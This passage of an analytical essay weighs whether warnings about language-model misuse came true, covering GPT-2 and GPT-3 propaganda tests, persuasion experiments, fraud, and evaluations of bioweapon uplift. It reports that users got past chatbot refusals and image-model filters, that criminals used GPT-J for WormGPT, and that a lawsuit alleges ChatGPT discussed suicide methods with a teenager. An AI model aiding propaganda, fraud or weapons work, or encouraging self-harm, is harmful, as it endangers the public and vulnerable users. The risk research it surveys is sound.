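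Grace's arithmetic applies to a lookout who both owns the sheep and responds to the alarm, but usually other people respond. A false alarm might do the shepherd a hundredth of the harm a wolf would. For a neighbour, who has a smaller stake in the flock and work of their own to do, the fraction might be a tenth, so the neighbour loses by coming if fewer than one call in ten is genuine. By the twentieth false alarm, the shepherd may still be right to call and the neighbour right to stay at home, so nobody comes for the twenty-first call even though neither of them has been dishonest or foolish.

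Roulston and Smith put this into their model by adding $q$, the probability that people respond to a warning. The expected cost of giving a warning is then

$$qC + (1-q)\,pL$$

and $q$ falls as false alarms become more common. Take a precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss. If everybody always responds, the forecaster should warn at a probability of 1%. If listeners are somewhat intolerant of false alarms, and confident forecasts are fairly common, the best threshold rises to about 30%, and waiting until then cuts the average cost by more than half. For rare events and very intolerant listeners, adjusting the threshold saves less than 5%. Such listeners act only on near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever come. Warnings of AI catastrophe seem closer to this last case, where timing one's alarms more cleverly does not help much.

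It is less clear how quickly real people stop listening. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to respond, and others in which they made little difference. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes mistaken. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions. Roulston and Smith also favour giving probabilities, because each listener can then choose how likely the danger must be before they act. The shepherd can act at 1% and the neighbour at 10%, and neither has reason to feel deceived. The early warnings about language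 models can fairly be criticised for not giving probabilities, whether or not the worry behind them was justified.

In the winter of 2024–25, a supporter of AI safety work looked for examples of people crying wolf about AI, having often seen critics make that accusation. The writer checked several published accusations, none of which cited a failed prediction, and then asked on Twitter for any specific forecast of an AI catastrophe that events had since disproved. Nobody supplied one, though the replies did point to some overreach. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed strict rules for a class of models that it thought could threaten human existence if they pursued the wrong goals. The class started at $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations of training, a level that a model anyone could download had already passed. Somebody also accused the protest group StopAI of having claimed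 that models above this threshold risked causing extinction, but the writer could not confirm it.

This search is better than nothing, but it was small and the test was lenient. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers mostly shared the writer's views. Calls for regulation and warnings without a date did not count as predictions, so people who gave only vague warnings could not fail the test. The writer did set a deadline, saying that if AI capable of taking power from humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf. The search looked for failed predictions of catastrophe, not of spam or propaganda, though the writer noted that misinformation and similar misuse were the reasons for GPT-2's delay.

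### Whether precautions prevented the harm

Defenders of the warnings can also say that nothing happened because people listened, and sometimes they are right. Programmers spent more than a decade correcting dates in old software before January 2000, and when little broke, many people decided that the Y2K problem had been imaginary. An observer sees only the harm that gets past the precaution, which depends on $p \times (1-e)$, so a low result may mean that the harm was never likely or that the precaution worked.

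Models that people could use without the precautions help to separate these explanations. The full GPT-2 became available this way in November 2019. EleutherAI, a group formed in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3 in the open, published the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021. In 2022, an international group of researchers released BLOOM, and Meta released OPT, though it gave the largest version only to researchers who applied. Publishers can attach licences that forbid harmful uses, but Kapoor and colleagues note that malicious users can easily ignore them. Publishers also cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers.

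EleutherAI knew about the fears of misuse and released its models anyway. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, told critics that models like GPT are simple in theory, as InfoQ (2021) reported. The group argued that well-funded organisations were already building such models and that a very small share of dangerous people would do nearly all the damage. It thought that trying to keep the technology from those people was futile. If that was right, withholding a model prevented little of the harm, and even a small drawback would outweigh the benefit. The argument is much weaker for ordinary fraudsters, who could not have trained a large model themselves.

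In 2019 people feared that GPT-2 would be misused, but OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during the staged release, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Six months later, Brown and colleagues still knew of no successful misuse by ordinary criminals. Refusals and monitoring cannot explain the lack of known misuse, because the downloaded copies had neither. More likely explanations are that GPT-2 was not good enough, that it added too little to what people could already do, or that few people wanted what it could do.

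An open release can cause harm that is widely noticed. When Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions, came out with open weights in August 2022, users easily got round its filters. Pornography made with its offshoots, including pictures that resembled real people, spread quickly. This case is not direct evidence about text models, but it suggests that people notice harm quickly when an open model gives many users something harmful that they want and the results circulate in public.

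Harm that people keep hidden can take years to come to light. EleutherAI published GPT-J in 2021. Two years later, the maker of WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals, told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had run on GPT-J since its launch. It would therefore have been too soon to declare GPT-J free of misuse after its first year. WormGPT shows that somebody saw a market for such a tool, but it doesn't show how much damage its customers did or whether they could have done the same without it.

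The open releases are also a poor guide to what stronger models would have done without safeguards. GPT-J had about a thirtieth of GPT-3's parameters, so its record is little evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had put GPT-3 on a public website in 2020. OPT and BLOOM were much closer to GPT-3 in size, but within months anyone could use ChatGPT for free, and fraudsters had little reason to use a less capable model. Throughout, email providers filtered spam and social media companies removed fake accounts, so the releases test only the effect of developers' precautions, not of these other defences.

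Open-weight models have since become far more capable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts them only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and describes their additional risk over closed models as still unclear. Safeguards that made no visible difference for GPT-2 could matter a great deal for a model that can give correct technical instructions.

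## Fears of propaganda, spam and fraud, and what followed

While OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2 model in 2019, it gave outside researchers access to test some of the misuse it had imagined. It also looked for people already attempting such misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported the results when OpenAI published that model in November.

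### GPT-2: convincing text, little sign of misuse

Kreps and McCain at Cornell University gave GPT-2 the first paragraph or two of a New York Times article and had it write the rest. They took 20 attempts from each of the three largest versions and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest versions, the figure was about 75%, roughly the same as for the real newspaper.

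Kreps and McCain had picked those samples by hand, so they ran a second survey in which a script discarded only text with common faults, such as stray advertisements. OpenAI cited the scores from this survey, which combined readers' ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability, when it released the largest version. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of ten, clearly below the two larger versions, which scored 6.72 and 6.91. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall.

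Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tried to make GPT-2 write extremist propaganda. They further trained four copies of the model, each on a different collection of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist or anarchist). No accepted test measures how ideological a text is, so they looked at the ten most distinctive words each copy used and at how cleanly software could sort the output by topic. They concluded that the altered models "can produce substantively consistent text". This was good evidence that somebody could misuse GPT-2, and better evidence than OpenAI had offered in February. These measures don't show whether the text would persuade anyone, and extremist groups presumably already have members who write propaganda without pay.

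In OpenAI's own monitoring, Solaiman and colleagues found that forum discussion of misuse had declined by mid-May and that participants showed little understanding of the technology. A few announced explicit plans, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could miss states, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. They also forecast that someone would have an incentive to build a simple public service for producing convincing messages, because getting a model to do this without constant supervision was still difficult. Such a service would let unskilled people do harm, as an easy-to-use app had done with deepfakes. They called this a substantial threat and admitted that they could not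 say when it would arrive, but their forecast has held up well.

### GPT-3: what it could do, and what its customers did

The most thorough early test of GPT-3 as a propaganda tool was *Truth, Lies and Automation*, published in 2021 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Researchers tried the model on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. In most of them, a person wrote the prompts or chose among the outputs.

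| Job | What GPT-3 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Write many short messages on one theme, such as denying climate change | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | Turn a headline into a medium-length story with a given outlook | Good, and consistent after further training |
| Manipulation | Rewrite a news article with a new slant | Reasonable, in a small test |
| Seeding | Invent material for a conspiracy theory such as QAnon | Matched the style easily; effect on followers unknown |
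| Wedging | Write messages that divide people by race, religion or other group | Credible messages within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Change people's minds about two foreign policy questions | Changed answers in a survey, with a person choosing the messages |

The last job drew the most attention. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2021), about 1,700 people were surveyed on whether the United States should withdraw its remaining troops from Afghanistan and whether it should sanction China. Some first read short arguments written by GPT-3. Opposition to sanctions doubled after people read five of these messages. IFLScience's *AI writes false news remarkably well with little human input* adds that readers found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when they already agreed with them.

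The doubling partly reflects how few people opposed sanctions to begin with, and many respondents had probably never given the matter much thought. CSET described a flood of automated propaganda as plausible but not inevitable. It considered its results a low estimate, because a government would have more resources and fewer scruples. But Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that CSET did not believe any existing system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 American election with a staff of hundreds.

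To find out whether GPT-3 helped propagandists, researchers had to compare its output with propaganda written by people. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) did this in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, for which they surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021. They took six short articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two of the original and three propaganda articles on other subjects, and had it write three new versions. Each respondent then said whether they agreed with the article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

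Among people who read no article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main point. The figure was 43.5% after an article by GPT-3 and 47.4% after the original propaganda. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles never made the intended point, which lowered its average. When Goldstein and colleagues removed those two, the difference from the originals was no longer statistically significant. When they also edited the prompts and counted only the best of the three versions on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, slightly higher than for the original propaganda.

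GPT-3 could write propaganda nearly as persuasive as that of real propagandists, and a fluent English speaker could edit it to be slightly more persuasive. The fear about its ability was therefore well founded. Since the original propaganda already persuaded readers, GPT-3's benefit to propagandists was almost entirely saved labour. That saving matters most to groups that can't afford writers or don't speak English.

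In its March 2022 review of misuse, OpenAI reported that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors attempting to misuse GPT-3. It had built its rules and monitoring around influence operations, but much of the misuse it found was of other kinds, including spam that promoted dubious medical products and people using the model to act out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses, and others were more common than it had expected. It had also come to suspect that short posts, which make a misleading story look popular, were a bigger danger than the long articles it had worried about at first.

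This is the first substantial record of misuse by real customers, but OpenAI did not break down the hundreds by type, so nobody outside the company can say what share were propagandists. It could also count only the people it caught, and a competent influence operation would try hardest to avoid detection. Still, the review is a useful check on the 2019 list. The people OpenAI caught wanted to sell quack remedies or amuse themselves rather than undermine a foreign government.

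### Clark's verdict after five years

In June 2024 Jack Clark, who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement and by then worked at Anthropic, reviewed the harms it had listed in 2019. He wrote in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that all of them had happened. But most had happened much later and with far better models than GPT-2, and so far they had mattered less than he and his colleagues expected. He thought the internet "still has integrity". He also thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been one that OpenAI never listed, which was people producing low-grade content in the hope of making money.

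Clark's main explanation is that he and his colleagues had worried about the wrong people. They had in effect asked what a malicious organisation with skills and money similar to OpenAI's would do with the technology. Very few such organisations exist, even among intelligence agencies. Most people who might misuse a model are lazier and less technical, and they waited for a simple interface such as ChatGPT. He saw the same pattern in synthetic images, where abuse rose once easy tools appeared.

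Solaiman and colleagues, including Clark, had drawn attention to the interface in November 2019. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which grew out of an October 2021 workshop, still listed the arrival of easy-to-use public tools as one of the critical unknowns. ChatGPT had settled that question a few weeks before the report came out.

Clark also concluded that someone who understands a technology may correctly foresee how people will misuse it but be bad at predicting when the misuse will happen, how widespread it will be and how severe. He thought OpenAI had tested too few of its claims. It had some evidence that readers would believe synthetic news, but none for its warning that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others.

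Clark also came to think that withholding the model had backfired, because OpenAI's departure from the norm of open publication provoked other groups into building and releasing similar models to prove it wrong. The evidence for this is mixed. According to Solaiman and colleagues, one group did publish a copy of GPT-2 partly to show that it could be done. But the makers of GROVER, which Clark cites as an example, released their model cautiously too. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, built a copy of GPT-2 but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers.

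Finally, Clark argued that falling training costs would have defeated any effort to keep models like GPT-2 private, even if OpenAI had persuaded every laboratory in the world to take part. A public estimate put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019, which he doubled to $100,000 to be conservative. By 2024, he thought the same job would cost no more than $500. He still stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor how AI systems improve and how they affect society.

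His account deserves weight because he is describing his own mistake, but it is one person's impression, and he offers no counts of spam or fake accounts to support the claim that the harm was modest. He was also arguing at the time against licences for AI developers and other strict rules, and an overstated warning in 2019 helps that argument. Of the four errors, he concedes that OpenAI was wrong about speed and suspects that it was wrong about size, but he does not concede that it was wrong about what language models would eventually be able to do.

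### State-backed campaigns and the elections of 2024

The clearest view inside a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything the site had published before the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. Until 20 September that year, its operators copied articles word for word from other sites, mostly The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. From that day, they had GPT-3 rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is known because they carelessly published some articles with the model's notes attached. According to one note, the text favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively, as instructed.

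After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day, on a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. Both sets were persuasive. The older articles were slightly more so, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Other things may have changed along with the software. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline.

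GPT-3 can't have saved these operators much writing, since they could have copied articles with almost no effort. But it gave them text that a search engine would not match to another site, and it let them put their own slant on ordinary news. Wack and colleagues think this material served mainly as a backdrop that made DC Weekly look genuine. The operation's main purpose was to spread a dozen or more invented stories, most of them about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that falsely accused President Zelenskyy of buying luxury yachts. Investigators can trace this damage to the campaign, but it is far less clear how much of it they can trace to the language model, since a fake newspaper full of copied articles might have launched the same story.

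The operation behind DC Weekly adopted GPT-3 more than three years after Brown and colleagues warned about the model in May 2020. By then, better models were available. After the exposure, the operators quickly set up similar sites under other names.

Many people expected AI to disrupt elections in 2024, when dozens of countries voted. OpenAI and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both reported little effect. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by doing so. At the end of the year Meta said AI-made content accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation on elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers had rated.

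Both companies were assessing their own platforms, and Meta's figure also depends on fact-checkers recognising AI-made content. They can often recognise a faked photograph, but text is harder. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Spitale and colleagues showed tweets to 697 people in five countries, who could not tell GPT-3's from those of real users. They were also slightly worse at spotting falsehoods written by GPT-3, with an average score of 0.89 compared with 0.92 for those written by humans. Machine-written text could therefore have been more common in 2024 than Meta's figure suggests. But if it had swung an election, opinion polls or the accounts of people who run campaigns would probably show some trace of it, and no well-documented case has emerged.

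### How persuasive models have become

Models could change voters' minds in experiments that year. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a Nature paper in which short chats with a model moved people in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. The chats had this effect even in the weeks before the Trump–Harris election, when most Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates.

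The largest study of why this works is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The early warnings were about articles and posts, so they underestimated how persuasive language models would be in conversation.

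The experiments did not support another common fear, that models would tailor their persuasion to each person's weaknesses. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to increased the average shift in opinion by less than half a percentage point. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked much better, raising the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In Science News, David Rand of MIT, who worked on the study, explained that a model that has to supply many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

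The same study weakens the case for relying on developers to restrict access. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate program to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small open-weight model. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. People can run a model of that size on a laptop, where no company can monitor its use.

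By 2026, models were more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders hold 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told which they were talking to. The models shifted opinions by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for members of the public, 6.9 for professional fundraisers, and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had been paid to prepare.

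Coaching raised the debaters to 9.7 but did not close the gap. A model typically sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the two sides tied. The models' advantage seems to come from making more claims, about 37 in a conversation compared with 12 under the restriction. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people mostly could not tell.

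The warnings of 2019 and 2020 now look too mild about what language models would be able to do. None included a prediction that a program would out-argue world champion debaters within seven years.

The effects fade, however. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the shift remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An operation trying to influence an election would have to reach people shortly before they voted or go back to them repeatedly, though nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

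### Why distribution may matter more than writing

An experiment pays its participants to pay attention. A propagandist has to find an audience first, and the average effect on a population depends on both:

$$\text{average shift} = \text{share of people reached} \times \text{shift per person reached}$$

If an operation got one voter in a thousand into a conversation as long as those in the 2026 study (typically 14 minutes), and each shifted by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.013 points. After ten months, about 0.002 points would remain. Replacing a champion debater with a model would increase the effect by about two thirds, while reaching ten times as many people would increase it tenfold. Hackenburg and colleagues also observe in their 2026 paper that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they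 persuade.

Writing is also a small part of the cost for any serious operation. If paid workers held a million conversations of 14 minutes each, that would take about 233,000 hours, or £2.8 million at the £12 an hour that the study paid its ordinary persuaders. A government could easily afford that. An activist group or a small-time fraudster could not, so a model that holds the conversations almost for free changes what they can attempt. But they would still need to find a million strangers willing to chat about sanctions for a quarter of an hour, and the people who did so in the experiments were themselves paid about £12 an hour.

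Outside experiments, an operation needs accounts that look real and that platforms don't remove. Andrew Lohn of CSET told a security conference in 2021 that the number of accounts needed was a major obstacle to spreading GPT-3's output widely. He thought defenders had little hope of recognising the text, so they should concentrate on the accounts.

Simple arithmetic supports him. In 2019 OpenAI built a detector that identified GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy. If a model wrote 1% of a million posts, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. Judging whole groups of accounts works better. The Middlebury researchers tested a detector that missed most machine-written text but hardly ever flagged human writing. If it flags even one or two posts in a hundred from the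 same network, somebody there is probably using a model.

Since before GPT-2, social media companies have checked which accounts share an internet address, how quickly they post and whom they are connected to. None of these checks depends on who wrote the text, which probably explains a good part of why fluent generated text made less difference than people feared. It replaced human writing, the cheapest part of an operation, but didn't remove the defences around the accounts, which were the expensive part.

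This may not last. According to Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), political campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Those users come on their own, so whoever runs the chatbot doesn't have to find a way to reach them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) point out that people are less gullible than is widely assumed, which may partly explain why mass persuasion is difficult. But as their title indicates, individuals can still be persuaded of false things once they are talking to a chatbot.

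### Fraud

Distribution limits fraudsters less than propagandists because a scammer may make good money from ten victims in a million people, while a propaganda campaign that changes ten minds in a million has failed. A language model could help a scammer most in the conversation after a victim replies, as Weidinger and colleagues had argued.

The donation experiment in the 2026 study is indirect evidence that this could work. A Claude model and eighteen fundraisers from a British firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate,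 but fraud can succeed with a single payment.

The experiment shows that a model can persuade people by text to give up money, but not how often that works when the request is dishonest. The participants gave pennies to a well-known charity that they had good reason to trust, and they risked nothing of their own, whereas a fraud victim hands savings to a stranger.

Losses are hard to attribute because the victim of a well-written message seldom learns whether a language model wrote it. The best-known case relied on faked video and voices. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including a senior executive, were deepfakes. For text, tools such as WormGPT are documented, but their existence does not show how much victims have lost to messages written by language models. Language models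 may well have made fraud more common, but that claim rests on much weaker measurements than the claim that they can persuade people.

### Harms that the early lists left out

In its 2019 list, OpenAI assumed that harm would come from people with bad intentions. The low-grade content that Clark considers the most disruptive result doesn't require them. Someone who fills a website with machine-written articles to earn advertising money isn't trying to deceive anyone about politics, and may not be breaking any rules. Each article does almost no harm, but together they make it harder for readers to find anything worth reading. By 2022, OpenAI had noted that fully automated copywriting could be good for the people selling it but bad for everyone who relies on the information around them.

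Harm to users is more troubling. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Such cases are hard to judge from outside, because a troubled teenager might have come to harm without the chatbot, and nobody can count the people whom chatbots have dissuaded from suicide.

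The 2019 post and the misuse section of the GPT-3 paper contain nothing like this. Weidinger and colleagues came closest with the medical chatbot that encouraged suicide, which they treated as a fault in the model's advice. OpenAI monitored the use of GPT-3 to find customers who meant harm, and could cut them off. A lonely user who talks to a chatbot every night has broken no rule, and cutting off the account could make matters worse.

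## How much dangerous knowledge the models could supply

In 2023 developers began to issue warnings about weapons, which are harder to check than those about propaganda and fraud. An expert can grade a model's answers, but testing whether those answers would help someone takes volunteers, a laboratory and months of work. Until 2026 nearly all the published evidence came from tests that used questions and written plans.

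### Why a correct answer is not yet uplift

Much of what a model could tell an attacker is already in print. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that scientists have published protocols for most of the techniques used to make a biological weapon, some of them decades ago. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, early sceptics argued that a chatbot could tell bad actors only what they could already find with a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, replied that getting one assembled answer is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing to find them.

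David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, told the New York Times, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," as reported in SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). This is a further advantage over a search engine, which is little use to people who don't know what to look for. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the chatbots' replies reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The dispute was over how much the chatbots added to what people could already find, but neither side compared chatbot users with people using ordinary searches.

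A novice also has to tell good answers from bad ones, and may spend two weeks following a wrong instruction that an expert would often notice. If a model gets each instruction in a ten-step procedure right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the whole procedure is correct only about 35% of the time, and the novice can't tell when it is.

Biology also depends on tacit knowledge. Olvera compares it to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and failing repeatedly. Even pipetting, the routine task of moving small measured amounts of liquid, sometimes takes students more than 50 attempts.

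SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) think this barrier is weaker than it sounds. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they separate routine skills from expert judgement. They say a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it, but that working out why an experiment failed in a way nobody has documented takes years of experience. They note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that high-school students take part in an annual competition to engineer living things.

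Those figures show that many people have the basic skills, though most learned them from teachers, which a lone attacker would not have. Both sides agree that judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker would need it. Jia and colleagues say the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Most of their argument depends on this claim, which outsiders would find hard to check.

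### Success as a product of probabilities

An attacker has to know what to do, get the materials, carry out the work and deliver the result. If each probability below assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded, the chance of succeeding at all four is

$$P = p_{\text{knowledge}} \times p_{\text{materials}} \times p_{\text{execution}} \times p_{\text{delivery}}$$

As an invented example, suppose that someone without a model has a 20% chance of getting the knowledge, a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of carrying out the work and a 10% chance of delivering the result. Multiplying these gives a one in 10,000 chance of success. If a model improves only the first chance, doubling it to 40%, the chance of success rises to one in 5,000. Even perfect knowledge would raise it only to one in 2,000.

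Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* applies the same reasoning to seven steps. If each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is less than 1%. Olvera concludes that help with some steps would still leave an unskilled person's odds extremely low.

This is right if a model helps with only one step, but it may help with more. A model that can explain why an experiment failed, for example, improves execution as well as knowledge. If a model raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing them all would rise from 0.8% to 2.8%, a 3.6-fold increase, though no single step had become much easier.

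People can also retry steps that fail. With three independent attempts at each step, a 50% chance of success becomes 87.5%, and the chance of completing all seven steps rises to 39%. But this assumes that the attacker has the resources to repeat steps and can tell when one has failed, which is the skill novices lack most.

The number of people who try matters too. If 1,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the expected number of successes is 0.1, and doubling each person's chance raises it to 0.2.

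### Early tests of GPT-3 and GPT-4

The Middlebury researchers who had trained GPT-2 on extremist writing later tested GPT-3. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) reported that GPT-2 had needed 10 to 12 hours of further training to write manifestos, and that it then wrote everything else in the same style. GPT-3 needed only a prompt. To avoid cherry-picking, they printed results from their first or second attempt.

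McGuffie and Newhouse first asked GPT-3 factual questions about extremist groups, and judged its answers generally correct. When they put three slanted questions and answers before similar questions, the model began to reply as a believer in the QAnon conspiracy theory. It also continued forum threads and wrote manifestos for several ideologies. They considered OpenAI's precautions strong, but thought that if somebody copied the model without safeguards, extremists would probably use it successfully with little experimentation.

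Their tests supported the claim about ability much better than the forecast. They compared GPT-3 with GPT-2, but not with what extremists already write themselves. They also did not ask readers whether the text was believable, but recommended a survey to find out. The factual answers were about organisations, which people could read about elsewhere. One answer wrongly said that the leader of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, had a seat in parliament, and a reader new to the subject would have had no reason to doubt it.

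Serious testing of models' weapons knowledge began with GPT-4. Before releasing it in March 2023, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, some of whom tried to get information from it about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI concluded in the system card that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone make such a weapon, but could shorten the research compared with ordinary search tools. The experts also found replies that were vague, impractical or wrong, and longer replies were more likely to contain mistakes.

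These testers knew what to ask and could recognise a bad answer, so their results show roughly what the model could supply to an expert. OpenAI did not compare them with a group that had only a search engine, so its statement about faster research was based on the experts' impressions. The statement was cautious, since it came with a list of the model's failures.

A few months later, Soice and colleagues described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They got answers about several stages of a plan. The exercise showed that refusals were easy to get past in 2023 and that the students could think of questions to ask. An hour with a search engine might have produced less, but without a comparison group the exercise couldn't measure the difference. Nobody tested whether the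 students could have used the answers.

### The first comparisons with the internet

Two trials published in January 2024 supplied the missing comparison. Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran the first at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Small teams played hostile groups and spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet, others with only the internet. Experts graded how workable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of team.

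OpenAI's trial included 50 people with doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and 50 who had taken at least one university course in the subject. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that would not refuse. Participants answered questions about each stage of making and using a biological weapon, and judges marked their accuracy out of ten. Average scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

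With about 25 people in each group, a trial can detect a large effect but will often miss a moderate one. The results are therefore evidence against GPT-4 having transformed what people could plan, but it may have helped somewhat. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, observes that people with some training may benefit more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. The experts' larger gain fits this observation, but the difference between the two halves is too uncertain to establish it.

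Both trials ended with a written answer or plan. They tested knowledge and perhaps some reasoning about the later factors in the product above, but participants didn't have to obtain anything or make it work. The trials also used models from 2023, and later models soon did much better on written tests.

### Scoring higher than virologists

In 2025 SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions cover practical troubleshooting in virus laboratories, the kind of thing a colleague at the next bench might know. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts took portions of the test and scored 22% on average. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

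The experts scored low partly because the marking was strict. In the recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and a candidate gets credit only for choosing all the true ones and no false ones. The models were marked the same way, so strict marking doesn't explain their lead over the experts. That lead was real evidence that models could do more than repeat textbook knowledge. Some of what people call tacit knowledge is judgement that experts could put into words but seldom do, and the models had evidently picked up a good deal of it.

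Anyone can now download models that do this well. In November 2026, Reflection compared its open-weight model Beam with 12 other open-weight models on a revised version of the test, using the 107 questions that need no images. Experts had scored 21.1% on these questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of 52% for Beam and 56.4% for the best model, GLM-5.2. On a related test about dangerous human pathogens, where 31% is above the median expert's score, the 13 models scored between 48% and 61%.

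Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning it made no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. This comparison does not show how much language models as a whole have added to that risk. Reflection also acknowledged that the virology test does not measure whether a model will provide harmful help or whether a person could use that help in a laboratory.

People using the models seem to do worse than the models do alone. According to the Hindustan Times article, novices who took the Virology Capabilities Test with a model's help scored 28%, while recent models without a human scored 55 to 61%. Some of this gap may come from comparing different models. But novices should have scored higher if they had just copied a good model's answers, so there was also a problem in how the people and models worked together.

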